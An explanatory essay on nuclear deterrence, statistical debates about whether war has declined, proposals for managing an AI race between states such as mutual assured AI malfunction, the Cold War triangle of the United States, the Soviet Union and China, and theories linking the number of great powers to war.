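On 27 October 1962, the worst day of the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without permission from Moscow. Another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain had lost contact with Moscow and thought war might have begun. According to some accounts from the crew, he wanted to prepare the torpedo until another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Witnesses disagree about how close he came to using it.

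Luck clearly played a part in keeping the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 from becoming a war. Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew that a war could destroy their countries, and they worked hard to avoid one, but that knowledge had much less effect on a Soviet submarine captain who thought the war had already started. The Americans also planned for an invasion of Cuba without knowing that Soviet forces there had short-range nuclear weapons.

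The false alarm of 26 September 1983 is weaker evidence. A new Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, because its satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, since five would leave the Soviet force almost untouched. A less sceptical officer could have passed on the warning, but his superiors would still have had to order a launch, and ground radars would soon have shown that nothing was coming. The Soviet Union was lucky to have Petrov on duty, but mutual deterrence also made the alarm hard to believe.

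Forty years passed between the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and the end of the Cold War in 1989. If the chance of nuclear war was 1 per cent a year, the superpowers had a 67 per cent chance of avoiding one throughout that period. At 2 per cent a year the figure is 45 per cent, and at 5 per cent it is 13 per cent. The absence of a nuclear war is therefore good evidence against a very high annual risk, but it cannot show whether the risk was tolerable.

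### Is there a long peace to explain?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of many kinds, including war, has declined. Several researchers have since asked whether the peace after 1945 could have happened by chance.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, explains a test, first published in 2018, of two ideas from Richardson, who also wrote the arms-race equations. Richardson thought that new wars began at random at a constant average rate, and that their sizes, measured by deaths, followed a power law, with many small wars and a few enormous ones. Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that they fitted both ideas. Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance of a given size fell roughly as that size raised to the power −1.53, so about 30 per cent of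 the wars that reach any particular size go on to be at least ten times as deadly.

Clauset then looked at the largest quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths:

| Period | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 alone | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The years after 1940 look much more peaceful. To see whether chance could explain this, Clauset generated many simulated histories, keeping each war's starting date but drawing its size at random from the whole record. About 62 per cent of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003. The pattern since 1940 would have to continue for about another hundred years to count as a real change by the usual statistical standard. The same model gives a 43 per cent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred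 years.

The 62 per cent figure favours the explanation of chance because it counts a peaceful period anywhere between 1823 and 2003. People who credit nuclear weapons have a reason to pick the years after 1945. If 33 wars began between 1940 and 2003, which is about the average rate, and each had a one-in-four chance of being large, the chance of five or fewer large ones would be roughly one in eight. That is much lower than 62 per cent, but still too high to rule out luck.

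Clauset's test also counts deaths regardless of who was fighting, so Vietnam counts the same way a war between the superpowers would. In an interview with Nautilus, Clauset accepted that a model that included who fought and why might need fewer years to detect a change.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted about two wars per century involving the whole system of great powers over five centuries, or a 2 per cent chance each year. At that rate, the chance of 70 years without one is 24 per cent, and it takes about 150 years for the chance to fall to 5 per cent. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he tested other measures of war and rejected Pinker's view. The Mershon Center at Ohio State University, where he worked, says he found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War but found no other downward trend in the past 200 years. Law & Liberty reports that he found states had started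 wars at a rising rate over that time.

Whether war appears to have declined depends partly on how deaths are measured. Pinker counted deaths in proportion to population, which suits the question of how likely a person is to die in a war. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so much that this measure almost always shows a decline, even if wars have stayed the same. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, repeated Clauset's test with deaths per 100,000 people and found stronger evidence of a change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found shifts in the pattern of deaths around 1910 and 1950, as well as in the 1830s and in 1994.

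These studies show that we cannot yet tell from the number of wars whether the danger has fallen, and Clauset says his results rule out only a dramatic change. Records of what leaders said and did in crises are better evidence about nuclear weapons. They show that governments in 1962 avoided risks that governments had accepted in 1914.

### Would AI undo nuclear vulnerability?

Fearon thinks advanced AI will not let one nuclear power safely attack another. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Even perfect missile defence would not be enough, since a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because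 the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

Paul Bracken is less confident. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) argues that AI can combine data from satellites, drones and hacked phones to track targets that survive by moving, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to the phone apps insurers use to track customers' driving.

Better tracking would help an attacker, but the submarine example shows how much the attacker would still have to do. The example assumed that each submarine's survival was independent of the others'. A cyberattack that cut off a whole fleet's communications would be more dangerous, because all ten submarines could fail together. Fearon expects such an outage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before communications returned.

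Fearon's argument assumes that states can repair weaknesses in their second-strike forces before a rival exploits them, as the superpowers did. He concedes that the repairs could cause an arms race, and that fear of a first strike could worsen a crisis. In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might start a preventive war because it feared an AI-assisted first strike that was never technically possible.

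The Institute for Law & AI considers nuclear deterrence more important to the AI race than AI itself. If deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If it fails, states will take great risks to restore it, whoever is ahead.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state about to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) would frighten its rivals, which might soon face either an enemy able to disarm them or an AI that nobody controlled. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first by secretly disrupting the training of its models and, if necessary, by damaging data centres. If every state expects this, none should try to dominate the others through AI.

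In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced AI projects need huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury. They suggest sabotage as a response to AI systems that design their successors without human help, and they want rivals to discuss such limits and eventually verify them. They also advise against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a serious escalation.

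Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates several objections from RAND researchers. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that neither would know enough about the other's progress to tell when to attack, so each might attack too early. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also questions whether rivals could observe each other reliably enough.

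The RAND researchers also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state would lose its AI project whether it halted the project or carried on and was sabotaged, but carrying on offers some chance of success. Nuclear deterrence works differently because an attacker would lose cities that it could have kept by not attacking.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it only slows a project or makes it more expensive. They expect self-improving AI to need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They also say that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* partly supports them, because it gives a reason to expect sabotage, though not a reason to expect sabotage to keep the peace. It treats the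 race as a Prisoner's Dilemma and finds that the United States and China would both choose sabotage, although both would grow faster if they cooperated.

MAIM assumes the mutual vulnerability that the ABM Treaty preserved, with data centres in place of cities. Mazarr's best criticism is that MAD worked because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM depends on pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be closer to Fisher's idea of destroying the German fleet, though the retaliation could be much worse.

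### Preparing to absorb an attack

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive an attack on its AI systems and to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not depend on winning the AI race or slowing it. The name recalls the Cold War idea that a nuclear force should be able to "ride out" an attack before retaliating.

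Mazarr proposes a similar plan, Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would watch the other closely and keep up with it in AI development. They would also disperse and protect their data centres, and prepare society for AI-assisted terrorism and accidents. Mazarr thinks this would be enough because superintelligence will probably arrive in many small, uneven steps, with no moment when one country can suddenly dominate the other.

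Both plans assume the Cold War condition that forces could survive a first strike, so they recommend much of the protection that MAIM discourages. The disagreement is over whether data centres are more like submarines, which the Cold War arrangement protected, or like cities, which it left exposed. Protecting data centres makes an attack less tempting if a country needs them to defend itself afterwards, but if they could soon produce a way to disarm a rival, protecting them would alarm that rival much as missile defences did before 1972. Data centres could plausibly do both, in which case neither treatment fits them well.

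### Détente before parity

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, proposes that the United States and China move quickly to détente, a deliberate easing of rivalry, based on an agreement to limit AI. He fears a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. China might try to take control of the island because it expects to fall further behind or fears an American cyberattack.

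Ferguson notes that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States in long-range nuclear weapons. He argues that China needs an agreement now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. The United States and China could also use their joint lead in AI to stop the most dangerous models from spreading, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

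His proposal assumes that the fear of destruction, which helped produce SALT, can help produce an agreement without the rough equality that accompanied SALT. The Soviet example counts against this assumption, but the Washington Naval Treaty supports it. Japan accepted a smaller fleet because it expected to do even worse in an unlimited race. China might reason similarly if it believed the AI company Anthropic's forecast, cited by Ferguson, that tighter export controls could give the United States about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It may be harder to persuade the United States to give up part of that advantage, as Hughes gave up American battleships.

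Negotiators would also have little time. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and the SALT I talks took two and a half. Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and the company expected others to match it within 6 to 18 months. If talks on AI took as long as SALT I, several countries could build the next generation of models before negotiators agreed on limits for the current one.

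## The triangle of the United States, the Soviet Union and China

President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, three months before he signed SALT I in Moscow. China and the Soviet Union had become enemies, and Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger used both trips to try to make each of them fear that the other would get closer to the United States.

Such a policy needs three players. The sociologist Georg Simmel often gets credit for the insight that a third party can mediate between the other two, join one of them, or profit from their quarrel (Faust 2007).

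Bargains among three states are also harder to keep than bargains between two. Suppose three equally strong states divide territory worth 90 and take 30 each. Any two could defeat the third and take 45 each. The loser could then offer one of the winners 55 to change sides, and keep 35 for itself. However they divide the territory, some pair could do better by fighting the third. Similarly, Gallop's model of bargaining before wars shows that three states may want such different things that no agreement would keep all of them from fighting.

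### Four kinds of triangle

The political scientist Lowell Dittmer gave the best-known analysis of these relationships. A strategic triangle exists, according to Dittmer (1981), in *The Strategic Triangle*, when all three governments recognise each other's importance and relations between any two depend on how each gets on with the third. Each pair can be friendly or hostile, which gives four types:

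| Type | Scores | When the great powers came closest to it |
|---|---|---|
| Three friendly pairs | 1 each | May 1989 |
| A pivot courted by two rivals | Pivot 3, rivals −1 each | 1972 to about 1978, with the United States as pivot |
| A pair against an outsider | Partners 1 each, outsider −3 | 1950s (United States outside); about 1979 to 1982 (Soviet Union outside) |
| Three hostile pairs | −1 each | Most of the 1960s |

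*The Impact of Trump Politics on US-China-Taiwan Relations* (Narii, 2017) explains the scores that researchers in Taiwan later added. A state gains a point for each friend and loses one for each enemy. It also gains a point if the other two are enemies, and loses one if they are friends, because they might combine against it. The pivot scores highest because its two friends are enemies.

If every state tried to raise its score, a triangle of three enemies would become friendlier over time. Two of them would first reconcile, each raising its score from −1 to 1. The outsider would then win over one of these partners, which would become the pivot. Finally, the outsider would reconcile with the other partner, leaving all three on friendly terms.

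The triangle moved in the predicted direction only about half the time. China and the Soviet Union were partners in the 1950s, but the partnership ended and all three powers became hostile to one another. The United States was the pivot for most of the 1970s but lost that position when its relations with Moscow collapsed. The scores leave out ideology, geography and domestic politics, which strongly influenced both changes.

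### Caplow's theory of coalitions

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow tried to predict which two of three players would form a coalition. He assumed that each player wants to control as many of the others as possible, that a stronger player can control a weaker one, and that partners add their strengths (Shenoy, 1978, *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*).

Suppose A has a strength of 4, B 3 and C 2. A would welcome either partner. B would rather join C, because together they outweigh A, and B would be the stronger partner. C would be the junior partner either way and could join A or B. Caplow therefore expects every coalition to include the weakest player, and the two strongest never to combine.

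Caplow expects no coalition if A is stronger than B and C together, because A does not need an ally and B and C could not win even as allies. If A is the United States, B the Soviet Union and C China, the American economy in 1970 was larger than the other two combined, but the American army was not. The prediction therefore depends on how strength is measured, which is a serious weakness in a theory based on relative strength.

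Caplow's 4–3–2 case fits some of the history. China was the Soviet Union's partner in the 1950s and leaned towards the United States in the 1970s. The two superpowers considered joining forces against China but never did. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action, and Khrushchev was not interested. Caplow would have expected that answer from B, the Soviet Union, but in 1969 the Soviet Union put a similar question to the United States.

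### The border fighting of 1969

China and the Soviet Union signed an alliance in 1950. They fell out after Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956 and sought coexistence with the West, which Mao Zedong considered a betrayal. Khrushchev stopped helping China build a nuclear bomb in 1959 and withdrew Soviet advisers the next year. China tested its own bomb in 1964.

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 men. The two armies fought a larger battle there on 15 March. In August, after another clash far to the west, a Soviet embassy official asked an American diplomat over lunch how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites.

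Soviet officials also wrote to Communist parties in the West, apparently to get advance approval for an attack on China. The scholar Coral Bell, quoted by Dittmer, thought the signals so clumsy that Soviet officials probably meant the Chinese to hear them and become more submissive. The Chinese government learned of the Soviet approach to American officials and that the Americans had rebuffed it.

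In September the US government said publicly that it would be deeply concerned if the quarrel grew into a major war. A few days later the Soviet prime minister met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport, and border talks began in October. China's leaders still feared an attack enough to leave Beijing that month.

The United States, as the pivot, gained from hostility between China and the Soviet Union, but a war between them could have crippled China and left the Soviet Union dominant in Asia. The United States therefore had a reason to protect a government it did not recognise. The American response may have helped to prevent a strike, but the Soviet Union also had to consider that a few Chinese weapons might survive and that it could face a long war with a country of about 800 million people. If Bell was right, the Soviet Union may never have intended to attack.

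### What the opening to China gained

Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971. Nixon then announced that he would visit China, and within a month the Soviet Union, which had been slow to agree to a summit, invited him to Moscow. In May 1972, two weeks before the summit, American aircraft mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, but Soviet leaders still received Nixon.

The United States gained less from the opening to China than Nixon had hoped. Both Communist powers kept supplying North Vietnam, which won the war in 1975. The SALT talks had already begun in 1969, though the opening probably made Soviet leaders keener to finish them. The clearest gain was military, because by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union kept more than 40 divisions near the Chinese border that could not be used in Europe.

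China gained more, considering its weakness. It had faced two hostile superpowers in 1969 and now faced one. Dittmer later pointed out, in a chapter for a book edited by Clark (2011), *The Changing Dynamics of the Relations*, that the weakest of the three powers had been able to change the alignment among them. Dittmer cites a study of official Chinese statements, which found that China's view of the superpowers changed markedly between late 1968 and early 1969, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and the border clashes. The study concluded that fear of a Soviet attack was the main reason for China's new foreign policy, though another scholar questioned this.

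Much of the harm from the American rapprochement with China fell on Taiwan, an American ally that China claimed as its own territory. When the United States recognised the Chinese government in January 1979, it agreed to end its defence treaty with Taiwan and withdraw its remaining troops, although it continued to sell Taiwan weapons. The United States gave up a commitment to a smaller state, whereas the great powers of the eighteenth century had compensated each other with Polish land.

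### War in Vietnam and reconciliation

In November 1978 Vietnam signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union, and the next month it invaded Cambodia, whose government China supported. Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful leader, visited Washington in January 1979 and told President Carter that China would teach Vietnam a lesson. Carter advised against it. China invaded on 17 February and withdrew within a month, after tens of thousands of people had died.

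The Soviet Union sent Vietnam weapons and moved warships into the area, but it did not attack China. Deng had kept the invasion short and limited, partly to avoid provoking a Soviet attack. His visit to Washington also left Soviet leaders unsure what the United States might do. The triangle may have made war between the great powers less likely, but it also made it safer for one of them to attack a smaller country.

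China and the United States were soon close to being allies. Because of the Iranian revolution, the United States had lost its ground stations for monitoring Soviet missile tests, and according to Dittmer, Deng suggested setting up replacements in China. A Chinese officer told visiting American senators that China would welcome a larger US Navy in the Pacific. After invading Afghanistan in December 1979, the Soviet Union was the outsider in the triangle, facing hostility from both other powers.

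China began to move away from this arrangement in 1982, when it announced an independent foreign policy and reopened talks with Moscow. It wanted the Soviet Union to reduce its forces on the border, leave Afghanistan and get Vietnam out of Cambodia. Mikhail Gorbachev met most of these demands and went to Beijing in May 1989 to restore normal relations. All three countries were then on good terms with one another, but only for a few weeks. In June Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing, and relations with the United States worsened. The Soviet Union broke up two years later, so the United States needed China much less.

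### Do triangles lead to war?

Randall Schweller argued in *Deadly Imbalances* (1998) that systems of three great powers are especially unstable. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* explains that if two of the three combine, the third has no other great power to ally with, so any friendship between the others threatens its existence. Three powers watch each other as closely as two would, but they have three relationships that can go wrong instead of one, and each has fewer possible allies than it would in a system of five.

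The study also explains why R. Harrison Wagner reached the opposite conclusion in 1986. If A attacks B and wins, C will be alone with a much stronger A, so C has to help B. A knows this and does not attack. The two conclusions differ because they depend on whether the third state will help the victim or join the attacker.

Which side the third state joins depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose the three have strengths of 9, 6 and 3, and victors divide a defeated state's strength in proportion to their own. If the weakest helps the strongest destroy the middle one, it ends up with 4.5 against 13.5. If it joins the middle state against the strongest, it ends up with 6 against 12. Schweller therefore expects the two weaker states to combine, since his states fear what the survivor will do next. Caplow's theory predicts the reverse for the same numbers because its players want control now.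 The two weaker states together only equal the strongest, so they can block it but not control it, and each would rather join it.

In 1972 China moved towards the United States, the strongest of the three states, as Caplow's theory allows and Schweller's does not. It probably did so because of geography, which neither theory includes. The Soviet army was on China's border, and most American forces were an ocean away.

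Schweller's main example was the late 1930s, with Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the three great powers. In *Reconsiderations*, a review of the book, Peter T. (2016) objects that its index of strength ranks Britain well behind Germany, although Britain had the stronger navy, an empire's resources and a more advanced economy. Schweller also sorts states by whether they accept the existing order or want to overturn it, so Germany's aims may explain the Second World War better than the number of great powers does.

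*Two's Company* looks for clearer cases in the ancient Mediterranean and early medieval China. It finds nine major wars in 174 years of tripolarity, or about one every 19 years, compared with one every 35 years in bipolar systems and one every 39 in multipolar ones. The second-strongest state started seven of the nine. But these wars come from only three systems, and the count excludes smaller wars because the records are so poor.

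The study requires a great power in the nuclear age to have an assured second-strike force. China had none, so the study does not count the Cold War as tripolar. This requirement removes an awkward case for the theory, but it also largely rules out Schweller's main path to war in any modern tripolar system, because two states can profit from destroying a third only if the third cannot destroy their cities in return.

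If China does count, the record is mixed. Chinese and American armies fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, when China and the Soviet Union were partners against the United States. From 1969 to 1991 there was no great-power war, although China was isolated and militarily weak at the start. The United States turned down a chance to join an attack on China, as Wagner's argument predicts. The theory behind *Two's Company* also predicts that when one power collapses, the others will seize what they can. But neither China nor the United States invaded the Soviet Union as it collapsed, and its nuclear weapons are an obvious reason.

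### The arithmetic of three-way parity

Two rivals can both have parity, meaning arsenals of roughly equal size. For three, parity becomes impossible if each wants to match the other two combined. Call the arsenals a, b and c:

a ≥ b + c

b ≥ a + c

c ≥ a + b

Adding the three inequalities gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c), which is false unless none of the powers has any weapons. Two of the powers can each match their rivals' combined total only if the third has no weapons. If a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c, then a ≥ a + 2c, so c must be zero.

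If the United States, Russia and China each tried to match the combined arsenals of the other two, the buildup would have no natural end. If the United States and Russia started with 1,550 warheads each and China with 600, the United States would need 2,150 to match the other two. Russia would then need 2,750 and China 4,900, after which the United States would need 7,650.

The problem disappears if each power needs only a fixed number of warheads that would survive an attack. Suppose 100 surviving warheads would deter one rival and 200 would deter both, and the worst plausible attack would destroy 80 per cent of a country's force. A force of 1,000 would be enough, because 200 would survive, and all three powers could have a force of that size.

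This assumes that an attacker can still destroy only 80 per cent of a country's warheads. If more accurate missiles, or the AI tracking that Bracken expects, let an attacker destroy 95 per cent, each country needs 4,000 warheads to have 200 left. A government that wants only a fixed second-strike force may then build as fast as one that wants parity.

### After New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries could leave China out because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted, each had more nuclear weapons than the other seven nuclear states combined. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China had increased its stockpile to about 600 warheads by 2025.

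Andrew Krepinevich of the Hudson Institute considers how many weapons each power would need to match its rivals, and warns of an arms race that nobody can win or finish. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, says in Axios' *A U.S. arms race with Russia and China could spin out of control* (2023) that the United States will not accept parity with either Russia or China, because together they would have twice as many weapons as it does, and that neither of them will accept less than parity with the United States.

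Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports a slightly different version by Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution. In it, the United States will not let Russia and China each match it, and Russia and China will not accept a combined total below the American one. Both demands could be met with, for example, 1,550 American warheads, 1,200 Russian and 600 Chinese, since neither rival would match the United States but together they would exceed it. The obstacle is that Russia would have to give up the equality with the United States that it has had since the 1970s, and China would have to accept a lower limit than either.

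China has shown no interest in joining talks to limit arms. The Chinese official Fu Cong said that China would join "the next day" if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that everyone knew this would not happen (Japan Times, 2020). Maurer and Maurer believe China wants near-parity and will refuse limits until it gets there.

The Atlantic Council calculated that the United States could quickly load one to two thousand warheads from its reserves onto existing missiles and bombers once New START ended. That could give it more deployed warheads than Russia and China combined, until they responded. The National Interest's *America Must Prepare for the Coming Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* calls pursuing such a lead a tragic mistake because it would take money from conventional forces. It recommends a force that could survive an attack by one rival, retaliate, and still deter the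 other.

This is the better goal because all three countries could reach it. The United States would have to give up the aim of destroying as many enemy weapons as possible before they are used, which ties the size of its arsenal to the size of its rivals'. Acton thinks the United States would lose little by this, because enough Russian or Chinese weapons would almost certainly survive an American strike anyway.

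Some evidence suggests that governments can tolerate unequal arsenals. The Atlantic Council notes that the United States does not try to match Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and that China was content with a small force for decades. China's present build-up could mean that it now wants parity, or that it fears for the survival of a small force as American missiles and defences improve. If China stops well short of the American total, the second explanation will look more likely.

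*Two's Company* predicts that Russia and China will stay together against the United States, which would leave the United States as the outsider in Dittmer's terms. Nixon won over China by exploiting a split between China and the Soviet Union that had already led to fighting. Some commentators hope the United States can now win over Russia in the same way, but Russia is mainly concerned with Europe, where it sees the United States as its chief opponent, and a Chinese army would be very unlikely to reach Moscow.

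AI could upset Caplow's assumption that partners add their strengths together. When two navies combine, neither gets more ships of its own, but a country that shares an AI model with a partner gives it a copy. A weak partner with enough chips could become much stronger very quickly, and would keep the copy if it changed sides. A leading AI power that wanted to court a weaker rival, as Nixon courted China, would therefore have good reason to keep its models in its own data centres and offer access it could cut off, rather than hand over copies.

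## Whether more great powers mean more war

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether having more great powers makes war more likely. In 1964, Deutsch and Singer argued that it makes war less likely, and Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite. Schweller and Wagner later disagreed about systems of three great powers.

### Pairs and attention

Deutsch and Singer argued that more great powers make war less likely, for two reasons. When there are only two powers, every dispute sets the same two governments against each other, and grievances pile up. With five, an opponent in one dispute may be a partner in the next, and powers outside a dispute can mediate. For example, Britain and Russia quarrelled over revolutions in the 1820s, then helped settle the Belgian question together.

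Deutsch and Singer's second reason was that a government with more rivals can give each one less attention. They assumed that a government is unlikely to fight a rival unless it gives that rival some minimum share of its attention. They did not expect a system of many powers to last forever, but they thought a system divided into two tight blocs would be less stable.

N powers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers make one pair, three make three and five make ten. Both sides can use this formula. Ten pairs are ten possible wars, but they are also ten relationships that compete for attention and might produce a common interest. The outcome depends on how fast the danger within each pair falls as the pairs multiply. In this table, each power divides its attention equally among its rivals, and the danger of war with two powers counts as 1:

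| Powers | Pairs | Attention to each rival | Total danger if one side's attention matters | Total danger if both sides' attention matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |

Five powers form ten pairs, and if each power divides its attention equally, it gives each of the other four a quarter. If the danger within a pair depends on how much attention one side pays to the other, the total across all pairs is 10 × 1/4, or 2.5. If it depends on the attention of both sides multiplied together, the total is 10 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 0.625.

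Richardson's condition for a runaway arms race multiplies two governments' reactions together, because a race needs both to take part. Deutsch and Singer had arms races in mind, and their argument works best for those. It works less well for a surprise attack, such as Frederick's on Silesia, which only one government has to choose. Governments also divide their attention unevenly. In 1909 Britain had seven other great powers to watch, by one common count, but its admirals thought mostly about Germany.

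### Buck-passing

Waltz (1988) argues in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* that when there are only two great powers, each always knows who threatens it and that nobody else will deal with the threat. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman could not dismiss Korea as a distant country he knew nothing about, the way Neville Chamberlain had dismissed Czechoslovakia in 1938. Waltz even considered frequent crises between rivals a good sign, because a crisis occurs when one state resists what another is trying to do.

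When there are several great powers, each can leave the job of resisting an aggressor to another, which is called buck-passing. In the 1930s Britain relied on the French army to hold Germany on land, and in August 1939 the Soviet Union made a pact with Germany that left Britain and France to fight it. Germany defeated France in 1940 and invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

Suppose that stopping an aggressor is worth 10 to every other great power, and that any one of them can do it alone but loses 6 by doing so. If there is only one other power, it resists, because it still gains 4 overall. If there are two, each would rather let the other do it. When they cannot coordinate and both reason alike, each resists with a probability of 40 per cent, so the chance that neither does is 36 per cent. With four other powers, the chance that nobody resists is 51 per cent.

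The problem is less severe because governments can talk to each other. The Concert of Europe partly solved it in 1832, when Britain and France shared the work of forcing the Dutch out of Antwerp.

Waltz also blames multipolarity for the opposite mistake, chain-ganging, in which states follow their allies into war. But if multipolarity explains both 1914 and the 1930s, it can't by itself predict which mistake to expect. Christensen and Snyder argue that this depends on whether leaders believe attack or defence has the advantage, so the number of powers is only part of the explanation.

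Waltz accepts that two powers will tend to overreact to each other. He considers this less dangerous than the miscalculations of a multipolar system, because at worst it wastes money on arms and perhaps leads to limited wars. That is too optimistic, since an American invasion of Cuba in 1962 would have been an overreaction of this kind and could have led to nuclear war.

### Five centuries of great-power wars

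Levy (1983), in *War in the Modern Great Power System*, covers wars between 1495 and 1975. Goldstein, in *Data Analysis 3*, reprints the full list of 119 wars, of which 64 had great powers on both sides. Sorting those 64 by the year they began gives the following figures, which count only battle deaths among the great powers' own forces:

| Period | Wars begun | Average deaths per war | Median deaths per war |
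|---|---|---|---|
| 1495–1599 | 27 | 33,000 | 24,000 |
| 1600–1699 | 17 | 225,000 | 108,000 |
| 1700–1799 | 10 | 349,000 | 76,000 |
| 1800–1899 | 5 | 464,000 | 180,000 |
| 1900–1975 | 5 | 4.3 million | 955,000 |

Wars between great powers became much rarer and much deadlier. *The Past and Future of War* measures frequency by the share of time that great powers were at war, which fell from 95 per cent in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries to 71 per cent in the eighteenth and 29 per cent between 1815 and 1914.

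A few enormous wars dominate the averages. Without the Napoleonic Wars, the nineteenth-century average would be about 113,000, and the two world wars account for 95 per cent of the deaths in the last row.

Neither trend follows the number of powers. Levy counts five great powers in 1500, five in 1850 and eight in 1910. His count is lowest, at four, from 1519 to 1556, when Charles V ruled both Spain and the Austrian lands. Eleven great-power wars began between 1519 and 1555, more than in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries combined up to 1975.

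Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, argues that Europe went from multipolar to bipolar between 1495 and 1559 and was about as unstable afterwards as before. Hopf thinks the balance between attack and defence explains the instability better than polarity does. In a 1993 exchange, *Polarity and International Stability*, Midlarsky and Hopf discuss periods that fit Waltz's theory better, including the early seventeenth and early twentieth centuries, when multipolarity went together with more conflict.

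### Why the statistical studies disagree

The word "bipolar" can describe how strength is distributed or how alliances line up. In the Second World War, strength was divided among several powers that needed each other's help, but they fought in two camps. In the early 1970s, strength was concentrated in two superpowers, but their camps had loosened. Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), points out that Waltz was writing about strength, while Deutsch and Singer's argument about cross-cutting ties concerns alignment. Because the arguments address different things, both could be right.

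Wayman compared the wars that began in bipolar and multipolar years between 1815 and 1965. He counted a year as bipolar if the top two powers held more than half of all great-power capabilities, and as multipolar otherwise. Multipolar years made up 34 per cent of the period, and 27 per cent of the wars began in them, so war was not more frequent in multipolar years. But three-quarters of the wars that began in those years were large, while three-quarters of those that began in bipolar years were small.

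That finding is weaker than it looks, because Wayman measured the size of wars in nation-months. Eight states fighting for four years count as 384 nation-months and two states as 96, even if the two lose more men. The finding does support the idea that wars spread more easily when several powers depend on each other. The results for alliances were mixed. A shift toward two tight blocs tended to be followed by more war in the twentieth century, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but by less war in the nineteenth.

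Other researchers got different answers. Wayman reports that Haas (1970) concluded that bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found that war increased after the number of pairs among blocs rose, which supports Waltz. *A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009), a University of Alabama dissertation, attributes the inconsistent results of earlier studies partly to their definitions. In its own test, systems with one dominant power were the most peaceful, followed by bipolar and then multipolar ones.

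How polarity is defined matters a great deal. On Wayman's index, the 1950s had the tightest alliance blocs of any decade since Napoleon, while on Bueno de Mesquita's they were among the four most multipolar decades. Bueno de Mesquita counted groups of states of any size. In 1960 one of the 11 groups consisted of Finland and Mongolia, and including it raised the number of pairs of groups from 45 to 55, the same increase as including NATO. Queen Mary University of London's *The return of major power war* treats the whole period from the eighteenth century to 1945 as multipolar, although Wayman's rule classifies most of the years after 1815 as bipolar.

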